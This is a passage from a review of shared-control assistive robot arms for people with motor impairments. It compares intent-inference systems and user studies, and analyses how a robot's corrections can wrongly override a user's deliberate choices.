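In the second study, ten other participants dropped a lemon into a pan, poured soup and stirred. When they began a task the robot hadn't seen, an older learning method stayed close to its maximum confidence and slowed them down, while SARI gave them back control. Nine of the ten preferred SARI. In simulations, SARI learned 20 goals without getting less accurate, but its help got worse as it learned more skills, such as stabbing fruit and pushing a bowl, up to a total of eight. Different skills can pass through similar arm positions, which makes them harder to tell apart.

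For the same reason, SARI makes its largest errors when a new goal is close to an old one. Suppose the user has always fetched a cup, and today she wants a glass 10 centimetres to its left. If the robot mistakes this for the usual task and takes 60 percent of the control, and each command is proportional to the arm's distance from its target, the arm settles 6 centimetres from the glass, where the two commands cancel out. If the glass were a metre from the cup, her commands would look unfamiliar and the robot would let her steer. The analysis also predicts larger errors for users whose past commands were noisy, such as people with a tremor or unreliable breath control, because more of their new commands then look familiar.

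Jonnavittula and colleagues also ran a remote pilot with one disabled person who regularly uses a robot arm. The participant watched the robot by video and used a wheelchair joystick to click buttons on a web page. Over six runs in total, SARI reduced steering time and worked against the participant less than the older learning method did. Because experts had supplied the demonstrations, the pilot tested whether the robot could recognise this person's commands, but not whether it could learn a task from them.

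Learning from such a user would repeat the spilled coffee problem. Jonnavittula and colleagues assume that the way a user steers shows how she likes the task done. If her best effort spills 75 percent of the coffee, SARI learns to spill 75 percent with less work from her. If she wants cup B but always takes cup A because she can't signal "right", the robot sees only reaches for cup A. It then learns to finish that reach after her first few commands, which makes cup A even easier to get.

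A caregiver could demonstrate the reach to cup B, since SARI can also start from other people's recordings. But the user would still need a command that distinguished the two reaches.

The robot's help can also make the recordings less useful, because once users trust the robot, they may stop steering and leave few commands to learn from. Jonnavittula and colleagues suggest storing only the runs in which the user corrects the robot, but a user who can't make corrections would then have no way to change what the robot had learned.

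### Changing what the joystick does

Losey, Jeon and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots*, change the controls instead. With ordinary modes, a user who wants to cut a piece of tofu and stab it with a fork has to line up the fork, turn it, cut, turn it back and stab, which takes at least four mode switches. With learned controls, called latent actions, one joystick axis could control stabbing and the other cutting, with no mode switches. The idea goes back to *Controlling Assistive Robots with Learned Latent Actions* (2019).

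The robot learns the controls from recordings of the arm doing relevant tasks. One network, the encoder, compresses each recorded movement of the whole arm into two numbers. A second network, the decoder, tries to rebuild the movement from those two numbers and the arm's current situation. Training makes this total as small as possible:

‖a − φ(z, c)‖² + λ · KL

Here a is the recorded movement, z is the pair of numbers, c is the situation (such as the arm's position), and φ is the decoder. KL measures how far the values of z are from a standard bell curve, and λ sets the weight of that measure. The second term is meant to discourage controls in which a slight push causes a sudden large movement.

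After training, the joystick replaces the encoder. It supplies the two numbers, and the decoder turns them into movement. The decoder takes the arm's position into account, so pushing right can move the fork towards the tofu when the fork is far away and turn the fork once it is above the tofu.

A caregiver can make the recordings by physically guiding the arm, or the user can make them with the ordinary control modes. Guiding the arm avoids the corners that a mode-based interface produces, but it records how the caregiver does the task. The user's own recordings may be closer to what she wants, but they reflect every limit of the old controls.

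Controls learned from recordings make common movements easier, but they can leave out ones that nobody recorded. Suppose every recording shows a cup sliding across a table and tilting to pour. The decoder learns to slide the cup with one joystick axis and tilt it with the other. If the user wants to lift the cup over a laptop, there may be no joystick position that raises it. With ordinary control modes, she could have switched to height and raised it, even if slowly.

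Losey and colleagues require latent actions to be "controllable", meaning that the user can move the arm between any two positions in the recordings, but this doesn't guarantee that she can reach other positions. When they add help towards a goal, they also train the controls so that the user can still head for any goal on the robot's list if she changes her mind. This training doesn't cover goals that aren't on the list.

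If the robot later learned her preferences from these motions, it might infer that she likes to keep the cup low. Its designers could prevent this by running the decoder on every joystick position to see which movements the decoder allows, much as they would read a mode table. They could also give her a button that brings back the ordinary modes.

*Learning Latent Actions without Human Demonstrations* (2021) has the robot learn its controls from varied motions that involve nearby objects, so that a joystick axis might control how far a drawer opens. These controls don't reflect one demonstrator's habits, but a user may also want movements that have little to do with an object, such as moving the arm away from her face.

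Losey and colleagues tested latent actions in four studies with non-disabled people, then with two disabled adults who had a combined five years' experience with robot arms. Both adults cut tofu and assembled a marshmallow dessert faster and more accurately with latent actions than with ordinary modes. This is better evidence than most methods in this field have. But the controls were designed for these kinds of tasks, so the results don't show what users lose when they want to do something else.

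### Guessing from the scene

Software that can interpret camera images may be able to suggest goals that nobody has demonstrated. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues built a fairly simple system of this kind, VOSA, in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025). An object detector counts the objects in view of a camera on the robot's hand, and a clustering algorithm locates them. The robot scores each object by its distance and by how well the user's push lines up with it.

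In one of the tasks used to test VOSA, the target stood behind two other objects. A comparison robot had only the two front objects on its list of possible targets and kept pulling towards them. One participant said it was "stuck in an infinite loop". Participants were slower with this robot than with no help, and none of the 18 preferred it. VOSA could detect the target, so it didn't have this problem.

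Seeing an object isn't enough to know what the user wants to do with it. Liu, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *CASPER*, use a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images in words. They give the example of a user who moves a jar of pasta towards both a laptop and a cooking pot. Even if the laptop is closer, the user probably wants to pour the pasta into the pot. CASPER works in four steps:

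1. The model lists plausible combinations of a skill and an object, such as pouring into the pot.
2. It chooses one after looking at images of the arm's recent movement.
3. The system runs the choice several times in parallel and stays silent unless enough of the answers agree.
4. It announces its guess, and the robot acts only if the user presses a key to confirm.

The agreement check reduced false predictions. But repeated calls to the same model share its assumptions, so they can all predict the usual goal when the user wants an unusual one.

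In *I See What You Want*, Jia, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained a model called VIM on 5,500 recorded robot episodes. VIM uses a few recent images and a list of completed actions to describe both the current action ("pick up the apple") and the larger task ("put the apple on the plate"). If the user approves the larger task, its description becomes the instruction for a vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions into robot movements.

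The other two systems also use vision-language-action models. In Liu, Yin and colleagues' *Adaptor* (2026), the user gives a brief, rough demonstration, and the robot completes the task by itself. *Assistron* lets the model do most of the reaching, then combines the model's movement with the user's joystick command at difficult moments such as grasping.

| System | User's input | Participants | Main result |
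|---|---|---|---|
| VOSA (2025) | Joystick with two modes | 18 people from a campus | Faster than unassisted steering when moving objects; about 10 percent slower than a robot given the correct goals |
| CASPER (2025) | Six-axis mouse and keyboard | 13 able-bodied people | 88.9% success, against 76.4% unassisted |
| Adaptor (2026) | Headset and hand controllers | 11 healthy people | 67–91% success across six tasks, against 33–64% unassisted |
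| Assistron (2026) | Speech and joystick | 17 able-bodied novices | 91.3% of subtasks completed, against 96.3% with the joystick alone and 13.7% with the model alone |
| VIM (2026) | Motion-tracking glove | Not described | 34.6% less steering time than with GPT-4o as the guessing model |

None of these studies reports a participant with a motor impairment. CASPER, Adaptor and VIM also used input devices that require good control of the hands. Assistron needs speech, and Belsare and colleagues point out that many disabled users can't rely on language as an interface.

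Adaptor comes closest to addressing differences between users. Its designers add random noise to an expert's motions during training so that the robot learns to recognise the same intent in rougher versions. After 30 minutes' practice, participants succeeded 83 percent of the time with Adaptor and 38 percent without help. But the noise stays in a narrow band around the expert's path, and a user who can never signal "right" consistently takes a different path rather than a shaky version of the expert's. The researchers acknowledge that the system still makes mistakes when someone steers very differently from the demonstrator.

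The results for VIM suggest that the user's movement adds fairly little to what the model can guess from the images and the completed actions. Jia and colleagues scored VIM's descriptions by their similarity to the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match. Its description of the larger task scored 0.776 at the very start of an action, before the user had begun the movement, and 0.849 near the end. The average score was 0.903 when both the action and the task had appeared in the training data under the same descriptions, but 0.717 when neither had, so its guesses tended to be worse for less familiar wishes.

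### When the prior outweighs the signal

Suppose the robot is holding a jug of water, with a glass and a potted plant on the table. The user wants to water the plant, but a pretrained model assigns that goal a 5 percent probability based on the scene, and assigns 95 percent to filling the glass.

If she has a joystick, each push towards the plant multiplies the odds that she wants it by 2.7, as in the two-cup example. Many of the earlier sip-and-puff user's soft puffs are failed hard ones, so if a soft puff points to the plant, each one multiplies the odds by only about 1.2.

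| Commands that point to the plant | Belief in the plant, joystick | Belief in the plant, sip-and-puff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 51% | 9% |
| 7 | 98% | 19% |
| 15 | Over 99% | 55% |

A robot that helps whenever one goal's probability passes 80 percent would start moving towards the glass before either user had done anything. The joystick user could stop it with two pushes, but the sip-and-puff user would need eight puffs. If a user's available commands were the same for both goals, the robot's belief in the other goal would stay at 5 percent however many commands the user gave.

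Relying on the prior is reasonable if 95 percent of users in this situation do want the glass, because the robot will then be right far more often. Starting from even odds, three soft puffs would bring it to only 65 percent, leaving it unsure what almost anyone wanted. But the prior causes mistakes for people with unusual wishes, and those mistakes take longest to correct for people with the weakest signals. *Assistron* involves the same trade-off, because its designers set how much uncertainty to attach to the joystick command. A higher setting is reasonable for someone with a tremor, but it makes the arm follow the model's usual movement more closely.

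Data on the user's own habits can correct a prior based on other people's, but only if the robot records what she wanted rather than what it did. Suppose the robot treats the 95 percent as equivalent to 20 past occasions, 19 with the glass and one with the plant, and then adds what this user does. If she waters the plant on 10 of the next 20 occasions, the prior for the plant rises to 11 in 40, or 28 percent. But if the robot pours into the glass all 20 times because her signals are too weak to stop it, and records each pour as her choice, the prior for the plant falls to 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent.

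### Proposing what the user cannot signal

A direct answer can cancel a strong prior. If the robot asks whether she wants the glass and her answers are 95 percent reliable, a single "no" brings the odds that she wants it from 19 to 1 down to even. It would take about 14 of her soft puffs to shift the odds that far.

CASPER and VIM both ask for confirmation before acting, which may be their most useful feature for someone with a severe impairment. The user who can't signal "right" can't steer towards cup B, but if the robot proposes cup B, she can accept with one puff, without making a movement that distinguishes the cups. The prior then mainly affects the order of the proposals. If four possible goals have probabilities of 60, 25, 10 and 5 percent, the robot would need an average of 1.6 proposals to reach the right one, and a user who wanted the least likely goal would have to refuse three.

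If the user refuses a guess, CASPER asks her to keep steering until it makes another, instead of offering the next goal on its list. Someone who can steer only towards cup A might therefore never get a proposal for cup B. Offering the next goal after each refusal would suit her better.

The robot must also be able to represent a wish before it can propose it. CASPER represents each wish as a skill and an object, and Liu and colleagues say it doesn't yet support particular paths or styles of movement. The user could accept a proposal to water the plant, but she couldn't use it to ask the robot to keep the jug away from her face. SARI does learn a user's path, but it would also learn the corners in a sip-and-puff user's path.

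## How much correction do users want, and when does it override a real choice?

A robot that corrects for a user's motor impairment may also override her deliberate choices. Suppose a woman is using a sip-and-puff controller to bring a spoonful of soup to her mouth, and she stops halfway because the soup is too hot. She has often stopped before because she ran out of breath, so the robot treats this stop as unintended too and brings the spoon to her lips. It could make the same mistake if she steered the spoon around a book or refused the last mouthful.

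This error most affects users who make the most accidental inputs. Suppose two users each stop the spoon on purpose twice during a meal. The first also stops it by accident once, and the second does so 18 times. If all the stops look alike to the robot, the chance that a given stop is accidental is 33 percent for the first user and 90 percent for the second. A robot that ignores a stop whenever this chance is above 80 percent would obey every stop from the first user but ignore every stop from the second, including the two deliberate ones.

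As with deliberate contact, the right threshold depends on what each error costs. If having to puff again after an accidental stop costs the user 1 unit, and getting hot soup at her lips against her will costs her 4, the robot should carry on only if the chance of an accident is above 4/(4 + 1), or 80 percent. Other tasks give very different thresholds (the costs are invented):

| Situation | Cost of ignoring a slip | Cost of overriding a choice | Correct if the chance of a slip is above |
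|---|---|---|---|
| Hot coffee tips towards the user's lap | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| The arm heads for a different fruit than usual | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| The spoon stops on its way to the mouth | 1 | 4 | 80% |

Setting the penalties correctly doesn't protect the second user. Her total penalty per meal is lower if the robot always carries on (8 units) than if it always waits (18), but always carrying on overrides every deliberate stop she makes. To do better, the robot needs a signal that she rarely gives by accident, such as turning her head away.

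People may also want less correction when a mistake would be serious. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) asked participants to compare robots with four levels of autonomy in household tasks. In high-risk tasks, such as making a snack for a child with allergies, participants had a significantly stronger preference for robots that prioritised their control. The calculation above assumes that the robot correctly estimates the chance of a slip, and people with a lot at stake may not want to rely on that.

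### Less effort without more satisfaction

Kim, Knudsen and colleagues (2012), in *How Autonomy Impacts Performance And Satisfaction*, studied ten people with spinal cord injuries who used a robot arm for one to two hours a week over three weeks. Some steered the arm themselves to fetch objects from two shelves. The others clicked on an object in a camera image, and the robot picked it up. By the end, both groups took about the same time. The automatic mode required significantly less effort, but its users were not correspondingly more satisfied.

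In this study, reported in Kim, Hazlett and colleagues' *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, the manual group averaged 2.19 and the automatic group 2.00 on a scale from −3 to 3 for a device's effect on a person's life. That difference could easily be chance, since each person tried only one mode. The automatic group scored higher on the self-esteem part of the scale.

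Within the automatic group, people who needed more clicks were much less satisfied (r = −0.90), while within the manual group the link was weak (r = −0.30). Kim and colleagues conclude that users tolerate their own poor performance better than the robot's. If that holds beyond these few people, a wrong correction will annoy users more than an equally serious mistake of their own. The manual group also became faster and needed fewer commands over the three weeks, and a robot that corrects everything could take away that practice.

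More recent evidence is also divided. In *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users* (Styler, Deng and colleagues, 2025), twelve people used a robot arm to get a drink and make popcorn. They did both tasks with a joystick alone and with a shared system, in which they steered the arm near an object, then tapped a circle on a touchscreen to have the robot do the precise part.

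| | Shared control | Joystick alone |
|---|---|---|
| Median workload, drinking task (out of 100) | 22.5 | 40.4 |
| Median workload, popcorn task (out of 100) | 24.6 | 50.4 |
| Success in opening the cabinet | Over 90% | 39% |
| Participants who preferred it | 6 | 5 |

The twelfth participant liked both. Those who preferred the joystick mentioned control, flexibility and the chance to improve, and several wanted to "beat" the robot's time. Those who preferred sharing control said it took less thought and helped when they were tired or distracted.

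This robot acted only when the user tapped the screen, so it was not replacing commands it had classified as mistakes. Five of the twelve participants still preferred to steer, which suggests that some users would want less help even from a robot that always inferred their intent correctly. However, all twelve were new to robot arms, and they used the shared system first, so they had more practice when they used the joystick alone. One expected to want more help once the novelty of steering wore off.

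### When users want the robot to do more

In *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots* (Nanavati, Pascher and colleagues, 2024), people with motor impairments said they always wanted to be in control and were wary of failures by fully autonomous robots. But they also wanted time alone without a caregiver, which for some is possible only if the robot does most of the work.

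Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, tested a feeding robot with ten people with mobility impairments and showed videos of it to eight more. In the low-autonomy version, the user chose how the fork should pick up the food, how it should enter the mouth, and when. In each of three other versions, the robot made one of these decisions. Participants had no clear preference for the more automated versions, and handing over one decision did not make the meal feel like less effort.

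That doesn't mean they wanted to steer. Even in the low-autonomy version, the robot planned and carried out every movement. One participant, who already had access to a robot arm, estimated that steering one piece of fruit to his mouth would take him about 45 minutes. The robot took a minute and a half on average. Another, with an injury at the top of the neck, wanted to give one command and have the robot decide the rest, but added, "what I do want to control is the speed".

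The six participants with the most severe limitations gave significantly higher ratings than the other four on questions about control, effort and daily use (p < 0.03). This difference didn't depend significantly on how much the robot automated, which suggests that they were more willing to accept the robot, not necessarily that they wanted it to do more. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think people with milder limitations expected more of the robot.

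Participants said they would accept the robot failing to pick up food about 30 percent of the time and making errors when bringing it to the mouth 25 percent of the time. But they had only seen errors that the robot recovered from after one try.

### Feeling in control without giving commands

In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) had 24 people from the general population steer a robot arm while software controlled its direction to varying degrees, from not at all to completely. As the software's control increased, the arm took shorter paths, but participants felt less in control.

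The researchers suggest that people feel less in control when the arm doesn't do what they expect. A robot could monitor this mismatch by measuring the angle between the user's command and the arm's movement. If the user pushes forwards and the software pushes equally hard to the left, the angle is 23 degrees when the software has 30 percent of the control, and 67 degrees when it has 70 percent. A large angle means the user is likely to notice the mismatch, but it doesn't show whether the robot has fixed a slip or overridden a choice.

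If expectations are what matter, a robot could preserve the feeling of control without taking any commands. *Control Without Control* (Gupta, Puthuveetil et al., 2026) examined two feeding robots designed to do this. Users of the first wore glasses that detected chewing, speech and head movements, and the robot waited until they seemed ready for another bite. The second used a camera to look for signs of discomfort, and adjusted its speed and how close it came.

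Seventeen people, two of whom had motor impairments, tried the first robot, and 26 people without impairments tried the second. Of the comments about the robot's responsiveness, 11 of 15 for the first robot and 13 of 15 for the second described feeling in control. One participant with an impairment said, "I'm in control of the meal". Some people who tried the second robot were pleased that it had become faster or come closer, while others were pleased that it had slowed down or stayed further away.

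The feeling depended on the robot reading the signs correctly. One person had to keep watching the first robot because it sometimes missed that they were still chewing, and others felt they had to stay "unnaturally still". A few preferred to signal by opening their mouths, because this clearly told the robot what they wanted.

A robot like the first one could wait while the woman with the soup is talking or chewing. But natural signs also depend on what the user's body can do. If a user's condition weakens her facial muscles, a camera may detect no discomfort even when she dislikes what the robot is doing, and the robot would then wrongly treat her lack of expression as approval.

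### Why one setting doesn't fit everyone

A robot could decide when to help by looking for signs that the user is having difficulty. Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020), in *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation*, looked for these signs in eight people with spinal cord injuries and twelve without. Each person did two everyday tasks, such as scooping cereal or unscrewing a jar, with a three-axis joystick, a head array and sip-and-puff, and rated how difficult each task was. One of the injured participants could not use the joystick, and another could not use the head array because of a neck brace.

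The table shows how closely each measure followed the difficulty ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one.

| Measure | Spinal cord injury | No injury |
|---|---|---|
| How often the user gave commands | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Number of mode switches | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Smoothness of the commands | −0.37 | −0.48 |
| Smoothness of the arm's path | −0.47 | −0.65 |
| Time taken | 0.29 | 0.55 |
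| Heart-rate variability | −0.14 | 0.10 |

Every measure except heart-rate variability had a statistically significant relationship with the ratings, so a robot could use the others as cues. But every cue was weaker for the injured group. Even the best one, the smoothness of the arm's path, accounted for only 22 percent of the variation in their ratings, compared with 42 percent for the uninjured group.

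The two groups also differed significantly in how difficult they found the joystick. Uninjured participants' ratings depended much more on the interface than injured participants' ratings did. Yet apart from how often people gave joystick commands, injury seemed to make little difference to the commands. Nejati Javaremi and Argall therefore think a robot could learn from both groups how to interpret commands, but should learn from people with injuries when to help. The injured group was also older, averaging 45 years against 27, so injury may not explain all the differences.

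A robot should be careful about using these cues once it has started helping. Participants steered without assistance, so frequent, jerky commands meant the task was hard. With assistance, the same commands could mean the user is fighting a wrong correction, and helping more would then make the problem worse.

The right amount of help for one person also changes over time. Nejati Javaremi and Argall point out that it can vary during the day with pain or fatigue, and over longer periods with rehabilitation, ageing or a worsening condition. Styler and colleagues' first five participants became so tired in a six-hour session that the researchers split it into two visits and excluded those participants' data.

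Suppose a robot measures a user's breath control in the evening, when 60 percent of her hard puffs register as soft. The next morning she is rested, and only 10 percent do. In both cases, 5 percent of her soft puffs register as hard. If the robot starts with a 70 percent probability that she wants to switch modes, a measured soft puff lowers that probability to 60 percent using the evening figures and to 20 percent using the morning ones. A robot still using the evening figures would treat most of her deliberate soft puffs in this situation as failed hard ones.

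### Guarding against wrong corrections

The simplest safeguard is to correct a command only when the robot is confident. This helps only if the robot's confidence is accurate, including when the user does something unusual. Fu and colleagues compared their system with CASPER, which makes a suggestion only when enough of its answers agree. Participants still complained that CASPER "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal". Average accuracy can hide such failures, so designers should also ask users to change their minds partway through a task, as Jain did, and measure how often the robot accepts the change.

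Showing the user what the robot has inferred lets her object before the robot goes too far. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, such feedback helped, but adding the probability of every goal brought no significant further improvement. In a cluttered recycling task, 48 percent of participants preferred a display that marked only the robot's best guess, and 16 percent preferred one with all the probabilities. In a simpler shelving task, the full display was the most popular. Spoken probabilities were unpopular, and one participant found them too distracting. The researchers haven't yet tested the displays with people who have motor impairments. Displaying the goal also wouldn't tell a user that the robot had replaced her soft puff with a hard one.

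The user also needs an easy way to stop or reverse a correction. *Giving Sense to Inputs* (Rajapakshe, Odobez and Senft) describes a robot that learns a path from two demonstrations and follows it by itself. When the user gives a command, the robot pauses, moves across the path in the direction she chose, and then continues from the new position. Twenty people without disabilities found a new way of matching joystick directions to these movements easier than an older one. Three wheelchair users also tried the new way. But the robot paused for commands in both versions, so the comparison didn't test how useful pausing was.

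This design makes it easy to adjust the robot's movement but not to refuse it. If the woman with the soup stops giving commands, the robot keeps going. If she tries to detour well outside the demonstrated region, it lets her go only slightly beyond the edge and then brings her back.

Users can also set the amount of help themselves. In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016) had 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, adjust how the robot shared control. All 17 settled on a setting. According to Collier and colleagues, participants chose settings that did not perform best, even after trying the one that did.

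Collier and colleagues let participants set the robot's share of control with a dial that started at 50 percent. In two thirds of the 192 trials, participants didn't change the setting while steering, and in 54 percent of trials the average setting stayed at or near 50. The starting value may therefore matter more than the ability to change it, especially for a sip-and-puff user who would have to stop steering to adjust it. Users may also keep a sense of control by deciding in advance what the robot will do. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, people felt strongly in control of an autonomous robot if they had programmed it themselves.

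Finally, the robot can keep its model of the user's errors up to date, perhaps with the method Barsoum and colleagues used to build personal control maps. Participants said which command they meant to give, then gave it, and software removed or replaced signals that didn't match. Repeating this briefly each day could show whether a user's breath had become weaker or stronger. But the researchers did not use the method to track changes over time. It also relies on speech, and Nanavati and colleagues found that the strength of a user's voice can vary from day to day.

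A robot that records every command it overrides as a slip makes the same mistake as the robot that recorded every pour into the glass as the user's choice. Each override gives it more reason to override the next command, so it should leave its own corrections out when it updates its estimate of how often the user slips.

### How strongly should the robot correct?

The case for strong correction is that leaving a user alone doesn't always respect her choice. People who failed to open the cabinet with the joystick still wanted it open, and the man who would need 45 minutes to feed himself a piece of fruit may not do it at all. A robot that sometimes gets things wrong may still let users like these do much more of what they want.

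The case for minimal intervention is that users can recover from many of their own slips, may mind them less than the robot's mistakes, and get better with practice. When the robot is wrong, the users with the weakest control signals have the most trouble stopping it.

There isn't enough evidence to say how much control the robot and the user should each have. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* points out that most studies of physically assistive robots test only one level of autonomy. The studies by Kim, Bhattacharjee, Styler and their colleagues compared levels, but they measured effort, success and preference, not how often the robot overrode a choice the user meant to make.

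But the two cases conflict less if the robot corrects some things more strongly than others. It could hold the spoon level however unsteady the user's breath is, since she is unlikely to want to spill the soup. When she stops, it could wait for another command before bringing the spoon closer. If the extra puffs tire her, she could choose to have the robot carry on by itself, as long as she has a reliable way to stop it.
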